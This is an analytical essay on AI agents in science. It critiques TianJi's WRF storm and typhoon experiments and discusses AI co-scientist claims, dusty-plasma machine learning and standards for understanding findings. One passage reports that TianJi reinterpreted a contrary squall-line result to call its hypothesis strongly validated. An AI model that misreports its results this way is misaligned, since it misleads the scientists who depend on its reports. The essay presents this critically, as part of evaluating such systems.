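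TianJi did this second half well. It completed the thunderstorm experiment in about 55 minutes and the typhoon experiment in about 130, and in each it repaired three kinds of error without help. In both experiments, for example, the settings gave the wrong number of vertical levels, and TianJi corrected the number to 34 and restarted. It also did well on simpler tasks, such as calculating a typhoon's total rainfall, which required adding two quantities that WRF stores separately. TianJi automates much of this engineering work, which Zhang and colleagues describe as a bottleneck in atmospheric research.

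The two experiments did not test the half that produces hypotheses, because the system received both hypotheses ready-made.

### Dry soil and a weaker cold pool

A squall line is a long row of thunderstorms that moves as a unit, usually with a pool of cold air spreading out beneath it. TianJi tested the hypothesis that dry soil strengthens this outflow of cold air and so makes the storm last longer. It compared a control run with a run with drier soil.

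| | Control run | Dry-soil run |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling in the cold pool | −1.52 K | −1.21 K |
| Form of the storm | A coherent line with continuous bands of rain | Fragments |
| Position | | About 280 km farther south |

Over dry soil, the cold pool was 20.4 per cent weaker and the line broke up. Both results count against the hypothesis, yet Zhang and colleagues describe it as strongly validated. In their conclusion, they write that TianJi verified "the hypothesis of cold pool weakening", which is nearly the opposite of what it set out to test.

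They reconcile the result with the hypothesis by distinguishing the cold pool's temperature from the strength of its gust front. They argue that dry soil makes the air ahead of the storm warmer and drier, and that this air resists the outflow less. The gust front would therefore lift air more efficiently even though the air behind it is less cold. Since the hypothesis was about the outflow and not just its temperature, the hypothesis could still hold under this explanation if the outflow really was stronger.

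A standard estimate of the speed c at which cold air spreads along the ground is

c ≈ √(g h Δθ / θ),

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, h the depth of the cold air, θ the temperature of the surrounding air in kelvins, adjusted for pressure, and Δθ how much colder the cold air is. With a depth of 1 km and surroundings at 300 K, the two runs give

control: √(9.81 × 1,000 × 1.52 / 300) ≈ 7.1 m/s

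dry soil: √(9.81 × 1,000 × 1.21 / 300) ≈ 6.3 m/s.

The outflow should therefore be about 11 per cent slower over dry soil, assuming the cold air was equally deep in both runs. If the cold air was 26 per cent deeper over dry soil, the two speeds would be equal, and if it was deeper still, the outflow over dry soil would be faster.

Lower resistance is a less promising explanation than greater depth, because warming the air ahead of the storm from 300 to 303 K makes it only about 1 per cent less dense. The warming also increases the contrast with the cold air, but Δθ already includes that contrast if TianJi measured it against the air just ahead of the front.

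The claim about lifting is harder to judge. Air rises more easily through a warm, well-mixed layer, but dry air has to rise farther before its vapour condenses. The cloud base rises by roughly 125 m for each degree added to the gap between the air's temperature and its dew point, the temperature at which it would become saturated. If dry soil widened that gap by four degrees, the front would have to lift air another 500 m to form a cloud.

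Someone with the stored output could settle whether the explanation is right by measuring the depth of the cold air, the speed of the gust front relative to the wind ahead of it, and how close the front lifts air to the cloud base. If the front was slower over dry soil and lifted air no closer to the cloud base, the explanation would be wrong.

The measurement should also allow for moisture, because water vapour is lighter than dry air. Maybee and colleagues included vapour when they calculated the buoyancy of their cold pools. An extra gram of vapour in each kilogram of air reduces its density about as much as 0.18 K of warming. If TianJi's dry-soil cold pool held two grams more vapour per kilogram than the air around it, its effective temperature deficit would fall from 1.21 to about 0.84 K, and the estimated speed would fall to 5.2 m/s.

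Both of TianJi's cold pools were also weak. In *A Characterization of Cold Pools*, Provod, Marsham and colleagues report temperature drops of 2 to 14 °C in 38 cold pools at Niamey, Niger. TianJi's figures may be averages over a wide area, which would make them smaller than readings at one weather station. Readers would need to know whether they are averages before using them in a formula for speed.

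### What other researchers have found about dry soil

The original hypothesis was reasonable. *Response of convective cold pools and precipitation to changes in soil moisture* (Drager, 2020) compared five simulations of tropical storms over land, started with different amounts of water in the soil. When the soil had less water to evaporate, the sun heated the ground more, which made the layer of air under the clouds deeper and drier. More rain evaporated in this layer, so the cold pools were colder, deeper and wider, and their gust fronts moved faster.

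The cold pools in the two driest simulations differed sharply from those in the other three. The wilting point, the soil moisture below which plants release little water, separated the two groups. Over bare ground, wetter soil received more rain. Over vegetated ground, soil slightly wetter than the wilting point received the least rain, so a comparison of two soil-moisture values could show an increase or a decrease in rain, depending on which values the experimenter picked.

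In Drager's simulations, the moist rings around cold pools disappeared over dry soil, and short-lived patches of moist air formed inside the pools instead. If the same happened in TianJi's dry-soil run, the cold pools would have had to trigger new storms at their edges mainly through lifting by the gust front.

TianJi's result can differ from Drager's without either being wrong. The total evaporation under a storm is the amount of rain multiplied by the share that evaporates. Suppose drier air raises that share from 30 to 40 per cent, but the storm has less moisture to draw on and produces 40 per cent less rain (these figures are invented). Evaporation then falls from 0.30 to 0.24 of the original rainfall, a drop of 20 per cent, which is about the same as the weakening of TianJi's cold pool. Adding up the rain that evaporated in each run would test this explanation.

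Heat from the ground could also have weakened the pool. Grant and van den Heever (2018), in *Cold Pool-Land Surface Interactions in a Dry Continental Environment*, simulated a single cold pool over dry land, once with ground that responded to the cold air and once with a fixed supply of heat and moisture. The ground's response reduced the pool's lifetime, extent and intensity by up to half. Much of the extra heating occurred at the pool's edge, so the pool shrank inwards.

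The breakup of the line fits a weaker outflow better than a stronger one. In the Sahel simulations by Maybee and colleagues, storms with large cold pools tended to form long lines, while storms without them were more isolated. TianJi's two main results therefore agree with each other, but not with the claim that dry soil strengthened the gust front.

Observations do show that dry soil can strengthen storms in other ways. Klein and Taylor (2020), in *Dry soils can intensify mesoscale convective systems*, analysed thousands of storms and found that convection in mature storm clusters was stronger over drier soil. The pattern of wet and dry ground matters as well as the average soil moisture. Barton, Klein and colleagues (2025) found that the largest storms were 10 to 30 per cent larger and rainier on days with a favourable pattern about 500 km across. They attribute this to stronger wind shear,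 which comes from the temperature contrast between wet and dry ground. In the simulations reported in *Homogeneous soil moisture fields suppress Sahelian MCS frequency* (2025), smoothing out soil moisture contrasts reduced the peak number of storm clusters by 23 per cent.

The way an agent dries the soil can therefore affect the result. If it halves the moisture everywhere, soils that are 30 and 20 per cent water become 15 and 10 per cent, which also halves the contrast between them. If it subtracts 10 percentage points everywhere, the same soils become 20 and 10 per cent, and the contrast stays the same. Running both versions would help separate the effect of dryness from the effect of the moisture pattern.

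### Did TianJi discover a feedback?

Zhang and colleagues write that TianJi independently discovered a "hidden secondary dynamic feedback mechanism", by which they mean the storm's shift to the south. The shift would be part of a feedback only if it acted back on what caused it. For example, the displaced rain could wet the soil farther south and so weaken the contrast that had moved the storm. Zhang and colleagues do not show any such effect.

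It is also unclear whether the storms themselves took a different path. Suppose a squall line has three equally rainy parts, spaced 300 km apart from north to south. If the northern part dies out, the centre of the rain moves 150 km south even though no storm has changed course. A similar change could account for some of the 280 km shift, because the line in the dry-soil run had broken into pieces. Tracking the individual storms would show whether their paths changed.

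Earlier work had also found that soil moisture can change a squall line's path. Wolters, Van Heerwaarden and colleagues (2010), in *Effects of soil moisture gradients on the path and the intensity*, ran WRF five times for one squall line in West Africa and compared the results with observations. The path changed systematically when they added moisture mainly to the drier areas, but only slightly when they changed it mainly in the wetter areas. They proposed that soil moisture alters the larger-scale winds that steer the line.

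Later research may also explain a southward shift. In *Role of Soil Moisture Gradients in Favoring Mesoscale Convective Systems*, Lu, Marsham and colleagues (2025) used WRF to simulate 22 summers in East China. The strongest parts of mature storms tended to form on the drier, southern side of sharp contrasts in soil moisture. They were 2.5 times as common near the steepest tenth of these contrasts as over nearly uniform soil. This soil pattern developed over several days, partly because earlier rain had wetted the north. If TianJi's dry-soil run sharpened a similar contrast, its storm may have moved south for the same reason. The agent would have to map the soil moisture in both runs to find out.

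### A warmer sea and Typhoon In-fa

Zhang and colleagues attribute the typhoon hypothesis to humans. It was that warming the sea by 2 °C would turn Typhoon In-fa of July 2021 markedly northwards. TianJi simulated the typhoon for 72 hours, once with the normal sea temperature and once with the sea 2 °C warmer. It switched off sea temperature updates during a run so that they would not overwrite the change.

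The warmer sea made the typhoon much stronger, lowering its minimum central pressure from 944.2 to 924.7 hPa. The size of this drop is uncertain because the simulation held the sea temperature fixed, whereas a real typhoon stirs up colder water from below, which weakens the storm. The path hardly changed. After landfall, the typhoon in the warm run passed slightly south of the one in the control run, by at most 0.3387 degrees, or about 38 km.

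TianJi correctly reported that the expected northward turn had not occurred. It reinterpreted the squall line result to save the hypothesis, but it did not do that here. The problem is in the explanation that follows.

Zhang and colleagues say in their explanation of the mechanism that the southward shift was about 280 km, more than seven times the measured maximum. This is probably a copying error, because the squall line also shifted by about 280 km, and a caption in the typhoon section describes its timeline as that of the squall-line experiment.

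The explanation also relies on patches of cold sea around the typhoon, which supposedly pushed it south. But TianJi had warmed the sea uniformly, which created no cold patches. Some parts of the sea were naturally cooler than others, but by the same amount in both runs, so they cannot by themselves explain why the paths differed.

Zhang and colleagues also describe the effect of sea temperature as non-monotonic, meaning that it changes direction at some point as the temperature rises. An experiment needs at least three sea temperatures to show this, because two give only one difference.

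The remaining idea is that a stronger typhoon interacts differently with the steering flow, the large-scale wind that carries it along. Zhang and colleagues call this intensity-track coupling. The idea is plausible, but researchers had already described versions of it, and in those versions the coupling led to a northward shift.

*Impact of ocean warming on tropical cyclone track* (Sun, Zhong and colleagues, 2017) used WRF to simulate two typhoons, Songda and Megi, over seas at normal temperature and seas 1, 2 and 4 °C warmer. The typhoons grew larger over warmer seas. The larger storms turned north earlier because they weakened the western Pacific subtropical high, an area of high pressure whose winds carry typhoons westwards along its southern edge. *Response of Tropical Cyclone Tracks to Sea Surface Temperature* (Inatsu and Katsube, 2016) simulated ten typhoons over seas 2 °C warmer and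 2 °C colder than normal. The typhoons generally moved north faster over the warm sea, and some curved back towards the east only over the warm sea. Inatsu and Katsube attribute this mainly to a rotating wind pattern that the stronger typhoon sets up to its west.

| Experiment | Typhoons | Change in sea temperature | Length of run | Effect of the warmer sea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TianJi | 1 | +2 K | 3 days | At most 38 km farther south |
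| Sun and colleagues | 2 | +1, +2 and +4 K | 10 and 12 days | Similar paths for 4 days, then an earlier turn north |
| Inatsu and Katsube | 10 | +2 K compared with −2 K | Short-term | Faster movement north |

TianJi stopped its typhoon simulation after three days, but the paths that Sun and colleagues simulated began to differ noticeably only after four, so the two results are compatible. In-fa might have turned north in a longer run, or it might have behaved differently because its surroundings were different. The evidence shows only that no large northward shift appeared in one three-day simulation, which is not enough to support Zhang and colleagues' claim that the agent corrected a flawed human hypothesis.

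Sun and colleagues also looked for the mechanism in the days before the simulated typhoons' paths separated. Once two typhoons are in different places, they affect the surrounding winds differently, so a difference in the steering flow may be a result of the separation rather than its cause. The same precaution would help with TianJi's claim. Its typhoons differed most after landfall, and comparing the steering flow at that time would not show whether the flow or the paths changed first.

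### Explanations added after the runs

The mechanisms that Zhang and colleagues present as TianJi's discoveries came from inspecting simulations designed to test other hypotheses. TianJi tested whether dry soil strengthens a squall line's outflow and whether a warmer sea turns a typhoon north. It then proposed that drier air eases the outflow, that a feedback moves the squall line south, and that the typhoon's intensity affects its path. It ran no further simulations to test these mechanisms. Zhang and colleagues report no ensemble, no mechanism-denial experiment and no test of the mechanisms against observations.

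Finding new hypotheses in unexpected results is a normal and valuable part of research. TianJi may have served as what Krenn and colleagues call a muse, but the mechanisms it added remain hypotheses until new runs test them.

The same group set a more cautious standard for TianJi-Environ, its air-pollution system. In the TianJi-Environ paper, Zhao and colleagues describe a summer ozone case in which the system tested whether haze changes how ozone responds to a 30 per cent cut in nitrogen oxides, gases from engines and power stations that help form ozone. It ran four simulations, with and without the cut and with and without haze's effect on sunlight. As expected, haze reduced the sunlight reaching the ground by about 2.3 per cent and the depth of the mixed air near the ground by about 1.3 per cent. But ozone changed by less than 0.1 parts per billion in every comparison. The system classified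 the hypothesis as only partially supported and listed the measurements it lacked.

In the winter smog case, the runs with extra soot were almost identical to those with normal soot. TianJi-Environ concluded that the extra soot had not taken effect in the simulation. A less careful system might have reported that soot does not affect smog.

By this standard, the squall-line hypothesis would not have counted as strongly validated, because the cooling, an intermediate step, changed in the wrong direction. TianJi-Environ's evidence is also limited. Turning on the code that lets haze block sunlight almost guarantees less sunlight at the ground, so that part of the agreement is weak evidence about the real atmosphere. Each combination was run only once, so a difference of a few hundredths of a part per billion could be chance. Zhao and colleagues do not cite the TianJi paper or return to its two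 cases.

### Runs that would test the added mechanisms

The table lists a test for each of the main claims. Every comparison would need an ensemble.

| Claim | Test | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Dry soil weakens the squall line's cold pool | Use at least five soil-moisture levels, on both sides of the wilting point | The cooling does not weaken as the soil gets drier |
| Drier air eases the outflow | Measure the gust front's speed and the depth of the cold air in the same runs | The front is slower over dry soil |
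| Dry soil prolongs the storm through its cold outflow | Switch off rain evaporation over both normal and dry soil | Dry soil prolongs the storm just as much without evaporation |
| A feedback through the soil moves the squall line south | Let rain fall without wetting the soil | The shift is unchanged |
| A warmer sea moves In-fa south | Use four sea temperatures and runs of at least ten days | The path does not change, or the typhoon turns north |
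| A stronger typhoon takes a different path | Strengthen In-fa over the normal sea by making heat pass more readily into the air | The path does not change |
| It does so by altering the steering flow | Hold the distant winds close to those in the control run | The shift is unchanged |

The test of the storm's duration needs four sets of runs, with normal or dry soil and with evaporation on or off. Let T be the average duration. The part of the soil's effect that depends on rain evaporation is

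(T_dry,on − T_normal,on) − (T_dry,off − T_normal,off).

If dry soil prolonged the storm by three hours with evaporation on but by only half an hour with it off, two and a half hours of the effect would depend on evaporation. The runs should be short, because switching off evaporation gradually warms the surrounding air. Even a stronger outflow might not prolong the storm, since the simulated Sahel storms lasted about as long without large cold pools as with them.

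Strengthening In-fa and holding the distant winds steady are complementary tests. Making heat pass more readily from the sea, while leaving the sea at its normal temperature, could lower the typhoon's central pressure to about 925 hPa. This would test whether strength alone changes the path. The extra heat might also enlarge the storm, so the agent would have to record size and strength separately. Keeping winds more than, say, 1,000 km from the typhoon close to those in the control run would then show whether the path changes through the distant steering flow or through processes nearer the storm.

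TianJi is fast enough to make many of these tests practical. If the squall line's position varies by chance with a spread of 100 km, five runs with each soil would probably detect a true shift of 280 km. At the pace of the original experiment, those ten runs would take less than five hours. The typhoon's shift of 38 km is harder to distinguish from chance. If the chance spread is 60 km, detecting it would take about 40 runs at each of the two sea temperatures. Simulating the original 72-hour period that many times would take a little under four days.

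## What is still missing after a mechanism passes in simulation?

If TianJi ran those tests and its explanation of the squall line passed them all, meteorologists would have a well-tested mechanism for storms in WRF. They would still need evidence from real storms, support from simulators with different errors, an account simple enough to reason with, and people outside the team who can use it.

### A prediction that measurements can contradict

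A mechanism gains the most support when it correctly predicts a pattern that its developers did not use to build it. Yu, Abdelaleem and colleagues ran this kind of check on forces that AI had found in a dusty plasma, in *Physics-tailored machine learning reveals unexpected physics in dusty plasmas* (2023; published in PNAS in 2025). A dusty plasma, like the one in Saturn's rings, is a gas of charged particles that also contains specks of solid matter.

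In a laboratory at Emory University, the researchers floated 9 to 18 plastic spheres, each about a hundredth of a millimetre across, above an electrode in thin argon gas. They tracked the spheres in three dimensions with a sweeping sheet of laser light and a high-speed camera. The spheres are negatively charged and repel one another, but positive ions stream down past each sphere and gather in a wake beneath it, which can attract a lower sphere. Two spheres at different heights therefore exert unequal forces on each other.

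The researchers divided each sphere's horizontal motion into three parts:

acceleration = forces from the other spheres + force from the surroundings − γ × velocity,

where γ is the strength of the drag from the gas. A separate neural network learned each part, using only the quantities on which that part could depend. Across five experiments, the networks together accounted for more than 99 per cent of the variation in acceleration in parts of the recordings held back from training.

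Yu and colleagues point out that this score shows only that the three parts add up correctly, and two of them could be wrong in ways that cancel. They therefore worked out each sphere's mass in two ways. The first used drag, which depends on a sphere's size, and calculated the mass from that size and the density of the plastic. The second used the fact that two spheres at the same height should push each other equally hard, so the ratio of their accelerations gives the ratio of their masses. Because this method gives only relative masses, the researchers set its scale with the manufacturer's figure for one group of spheres. The two sets of masses agreed closely, although nothing in the training had required them to.

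The networks also contradicted a standard theory. It holds that a sphere's charge q grows with its mass m as

q ∝ m^p, with p = 1/3.

The measured p ranged from 0.30 to 0.80. If p were 1/3, as expected, a sphere four times as heavy as another should carry about 1.6 times its charge, but with p = 0.80 it carries about 3 times its charge. To check that their method had not created the discrepancy, the researchers simulated spheres with p exactly 1/3. The method recovered the simulated charges well, so the discrepancy in the real data is probably genuine.

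Yu and colleagues report that p rises with gas pressure, but this is less certain because their five experiments covered only three pressures. In an earlier conference abstract, *Infer force laws in many-body dusty plasma systems*, Yu, Burton and colleagues had presented a single value of 0.74 as a new scaling law. The researchers also don't know why p differs from 1/3. Collisions between ions and gas atoms are the obvious possible explanation, but they should make p smaller than 1/3. The study therefore provides good evidence for a new regularity, but the mechanism behind it is still unknown.

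The unequal forces were less surprising. In Emory University's *AI Reveals Unexpected New Physics in Dusty Plasma* (2025), co-author Ilya Nemenman says some physicists had expected them and the study added a precise description. He also says the team needed more than a year of weekly discussions to find the right structure for the network.

A comparable test of TianJi's squall line mechanism could use weather stations. If dry soil weakens cold pools, stations should record smaller temperature drops when squall lines cross dry ground than when similar ones cross wet ground. The Hamburg mast recorded larger drops in dry air, but air can be dry over wet soil, so those readings do not show how soil moisture affects cold pools.

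### A match with unpublished experiments

In a well-known case, Google's AI co-scientist, a group of agents that propose, debate and rank hypotheses, produced a hypothesis that matched laboratory results about viruses that infect bacteria. Such a virus has a head that holds its DNA and a tail that injects it. Cognitive Revolution's *What did Google's AI Co-Scientist "Discover"?* explains that some stretches of bacterial DNA, called cf-PICIs, encode a head but no tail, yet spread between different bacteria. José Penadés, Tiago Costa and their colleagues at Imperial College London had spent years finding out that cf-PICIs spread this way because their heads attach to the tails of various other viruses.

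In *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer*, Gottweis, Penades and colleagues (2025) asked the AI system the question before the answer was public. The system took two days and ranked the correct mechanism first, according to its developers' account, *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*.

Because the result was unpublished, the system could not have copied it from a paper. But the blog post *ay ay ay ai* notes that all the background the researchers gave the system was already public, and Penadés has said that the pieces of the answer had been published separately. Combining published pieces can still be a real contribution. King recalls that in 1986 Don Swanson linked fish oil to Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder, by connecting papers that nobody had brought together.

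The experiments establish the mechanism whether or not an AI system proposed it. The system's agreement with the experiments is only weak evidence that it proposes good hypotheses, because it comes from a single question. If specialists could have listed ten plausible answers, for example, a random ranking would have had a one in ten chance of putting the right one first. The researchers also chose a question that they knew had an answer. A fairer measure would be the system's success rate on many questions, including those it got wrong.

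The system also offered four other hypotheses. Penadés said they all made sense and that his group was now working on one the group had never considered. That hypothesis will be a harder test, because nobody knew the answer when the system proposed it.

In other cases the experiment came after the proposal. *Google's AI co-scientist just solved a biological mystery* (Dolan, 2025) reports that drug candidates the system identified reduced scarring in a laboratory model of liver disease. This supports the claim that the drugs work, but not necessarily the reason given for choosing them. King's robot scientist Adam went further towards testing explanations. It chose experiments that could distinguish between competing hypotheses about yeast genes, ran the experiments with laboratory robots and revised the probability of each hypothesis.

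### How independent is a second simulator?

Atmospheric scientists can rarely experiment on the real system, so they often turn to a second simulator. In *Identifying Energy Balance Drivers of Greenland Ice Sheet Surface Melt*, Yin, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) looked for causes of summer melting in many simulations by the global climate model CESM2. They used a causal-discovery algorithm, which looks for quantities that remain related after controlling for the others, then tries to infer which affects which. They evaluated the results against two regional climate models with finer grids.

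The algorithm found links to melting from two flows of heat out of the air, one from its warmth and one from its moisture, and a link from melting to the sunlight that the surface absorbs. Yin and colleagues interpret this last link as a sign of a known feedback, in which melting darkens the surface, the darker surface absorbs more sunlight, and more ice melts. The link is only half of that loop, and an algorithm of this kind could not find both halves at once because it does not allow loops within a single month. A simulation with the surface's brightness held fixed would test the feedback more directly.

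The regional models are a useful check because their finer grids better represent the narrow melting edge of the ice sheet, so they can expose errors that come from CESM2's coarse grid. But a regional model takes the weather at its boundaries from another source. If that source is CESM2, errors in the winds and temperatures that reach Greenland pass into both models. The formulas for how snow darkens as it melts may also be based on the same field measurements, in which case the models could agree on the feedback and all get its strength wrong.

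A simple formula shows how quickly shared errors reduce the value of extra models. If n simulators have errors of equal size, and the correlation between any two of them is ρ, their average is as accurate as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent simulators. With three models and an invented correlation of 0.7, this gives 1.25. Adding more models of the same kind could never raise it above about 1.4. The common design of the Polar Amplification project makes its models easier to compare, but it cannot remove errors that they share.

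Researchers have to check whether two simulators are independent for each link in the mechanism, because the simulators may use separate formulas for cloud droplets but the same code for heat radiation. For TianJi's squall line, the second simulator should at least compute rain evaporation and the soil's release of water with formulas developed separately from those in WRF.

### A model small enough to reason with

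A mechanism can hold in several large simulators even though nobody can predict what would happen next without running them again. Held proposed building simpler models as well. A reduced model includes only the links that the mechanism claims. If this model still produces the effect, and stops producing it when one link is removed, those links are enough to explain the effect in outline.

The Emory laboratory later did this for a feedback in dusty plasma. *Nonreciprocal interactions drive intermittent melting of Coulomb clusters* (Shu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies small groups of spheres that form an orderly, rotating pattern that occasionally breaks up violently and then re-forms. People proposed the explanation, although they drew on the earlier work with neural networks.

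Before a breakup, the whole cluster bobs up and down while its radius grows and shrinks. The researchers call the change in radius breathing. A cluster of three spheres bobbed 14.57 times per second and breathed 7.42 times, a ratio of nearly two to one. Bobbing changes the charge on the spheres and therefore how strongly they repel each other. Because these changes come at about twice the breathing frequency, they strengthen the breathing, much as a child on a swing goes higher by standing and squatting twice per swing. When breathing brings the spheres together, their wakes pull the cluster down, which strengthens the bobbing.

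The reduced model has one equation for breathing, x, and one for bobbing, z:

x″ + γx′ + ω₁²(1 + εz)x = 0

z″ + γz′ + ω₂²z = a cos(ω₂t) + f₁x + f₂x².

One prime means a rate of change and two primes an acceleration. The natural frequencies are ω₁ and ω₂, ε is the effect of bobbing on breathing, and a is the strength of a steady outside push. The last two terms are the downward pull from the wakes. Because x² oscillates twice as fast as x, the final term pushes the bobbing at close to its own frequency and closes the loop. The breathing then grows at a rate of about

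g₀ + kA²,

where A is the size of the breathing, g₀ the growth rate without the loop, and k is proportional to εf₂. Anyone can now see that doubling the breathing quadruples the loop's contribution, and that cutting either link removes it.

A more detailed simulation supports this account. Without the wakes, the simulated cluster broke up only when the researchers shook it unrealistically hard, and a weak extra bobbing at half the usual frequency disappeared. Real clusters of 2, 3 and 7 spheres had this extra bobbing, but a cluster of 18 did not. The mechanism implies this difference, because the inner and outer spheres of the larger cluster do not move in and out together, so the downward pulls do not add up. The larger cluster still broke up, though less violently, so clusters can also break up without this feedback.

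The reduced model replaces the plasma's random fluctuations with a steady push and does not describe how the pattern re-forms. The researchers measured the wakes' pull in their simulation, but their main evidence for that pull in the real clusters is the extra bobbing.

Reduced models can also work for the atmosphere. Mindlin, Shepherd and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and predicting the Southern Hemisphere Eddy Driven Jet*, described changes in the southern summer jet stream as a sum:

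change in wind = β₁D₁ + β₂D₂ + … + β₅D₅.

Each D is the change in one influence, such as tropical warming or the strength of the high-altitude winds around the pole, and each β is the wind's response to it. The researchers estimated the responses from a weather record after removing its linear trend, then used them to calculate the trend from 1950 to 2023. The sum reproduced both the jet's shift towards the pole and its strengthening. The average of the large climate models matched the shift but underestimated the strengthening.

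This is a good result for such a small model, but the researchers drew the causal diagram themselves and used the data only to estimate the size of each response. The jet's response to warming also needs care, because global warming moved the jet towards the pole in the weather record, while warmer periods moved it towards the equator in simulations without human influence. Mindlin and colleagues explain that natural swings in temperature and warming from greenhouse gases affect the wind differently.

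### Can other scientists use it?

In May 2026 the first dusty-plasma study won a PNAS prize that goes to six research teams a year, according to Emory University's *Emory scientists receive Cozzarelli Prize for discovery of new physics* (2026). The prize shows that other scientists value the result, but not that they can reason with it. The second study doesn't show that other scientists can reason with it either, because it came from the same laboratory and shares two authors with the first.

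A better test, in the spirit of Barman and colleagues, would give outsiders a new what-if question and no access to the AI system or the simulator. They could be asked, for instance, how much harder one must push a cluster to start the breathing if the gas pressure doubles. When the bobbing is exactly twice as fast as the breathing, Shu and colleagues' formula for growth without the loop is

g₀ = −γ/2 + aεω₁ / (4γω₂).

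Growth starts when g₀ rises above zero, which requires a > 2γ²ω₂ / (εω₁). The drag γ is proportional to pressure, so doubling the pressure quadruples the push needed if the plasma is otherwise unchanged. Someone who understands the mechanism would state that condition, because pressure can also affect the charge on the spheres. A laboratory experiment could then test this prediction.

Heidari and Mohseni propose that science keep track of which findings have reached this stage. They call a finding verified if researchers have checked it by methods their community accepts, such as replication or a computer-checked proof. It becomes understood when members of the community can also explain, defend and contest it. As AI systems may verify findings faster than people can absorb them, Heidari and Mohseni suggest four rules for managing the gap:

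- A paper that reports a finding by AI states whether any human can explain why it holds.
- A paper whose argument relies on a finding that nobody understands says so.
- Funders pay for the work of explaining such findings, and institutions give credit for it.
- That work starts with findings whose failure would be costly or hard to reverse, those on which many others depend, and those that affect decisions about human goals.

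The second rule would be especially useful for simulated mechanisms. If a later paper used TianJi's account of dry soil to design a flood warning, readers would know that part of its argument was unexplained.

Heidari and Mohseni count authors' own checks as verification, so a result that WRF reproduces on every run could qualify as verified even if real storms behave differently. The label "verified in WRF" would be clearer. Their definition of "understood" is also loose, because the authors belong to the community and their own understanding could be enough. Requiring an explanation from someone outside the team would make the label "understood" harder to earn and more informative.

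Authors have an incentive to claim to understand their results. Heidari and Mohseni answer that colleagues can expose a false claim by asking questions in talks, examinations and peer review. This is plausible for prominent findings, but reviewers are already scarce, and many papers may never face such questions.

### Is reliable control enough?

Some philosophers would ask for less. Heidari and Mohseni cite Ortmann, who argues that relying on an AI system requires only that it has proved reliable. Anaesthetics and lithium are strong examples from medicine, and so is aspirin, which doctors gave patients for some seventy years before John Vane showed in 1971 how it acts. Waiting for that explanation would have left many people in needless pain.

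Heidari and Mohseni accept such uses. They also allow the research itself to put speed before understanding, but only if the stakes are exceptional, the people affected or their representatives decide democratically, the researchers disclose the decision, and explaining the results takes priority later.

Clinical trials justify using such medicines, but a mechanism that has passed only in simulation has no equivalent evidence behind it. Reliable control is enough when people can keep testing it on the real system, conditions stay much the same, and mistakes show up quickly and do little harm. A forecaster could safely use an unexplained rule about storm paths if it had worked for twenty summers. But the rule would be a poor guide after farmers started irrigating the region, because its record comes from different conditions.

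### A scale from prediction to shared understanding

The table grades claims by the evidence behind them, which can arrive in any order. Aspirin had strong evidence from patients long before its mechanism was known, and the unusual charges in the dusty plasma have laboratory evidence but no agreed explanation. Such a claim should be graded separately on each row.

| Grade | Evidence required | An example that meets it |
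|---|---|---|
| Predicts | Correct forecasts for data not used in building the model | The transformer that predicted planets' orbits |
| Gives the effect of an intervention in a simulator | Control and perturbed runs, with enough of them to rule out chance | Simulated cold pools shrink when less rain evaporates |
| Works as a mechanism in one simulator | Measurements of each link, and runs in which cutting a link changes the result as predicted | Clouds and radiation strengthen the simulated Madden–Julian oscillation |
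| Holds in other simulators | The same links in models with separately developed formulas for them | In part, the jet's shift after sea-ice loss in 16 atmosphere models, which may share errors |
| Holds in the world | Observations or experiments that could have contradicted the mechanism and that its rivals do not predict equally well | cf-PICIs spread by using other viruses' tails |
| Has an account that people can reason with | A reduced model that shows the effect and loses it when a claimed link is cut | The feedback between bobbing and breathing in small clusters |
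| Understood by a community | Scientists outside the team answer new what-if questions without the AI system, observations bear them out, and they can teach others to do the same | Evaporating rain cools the air under a storm |
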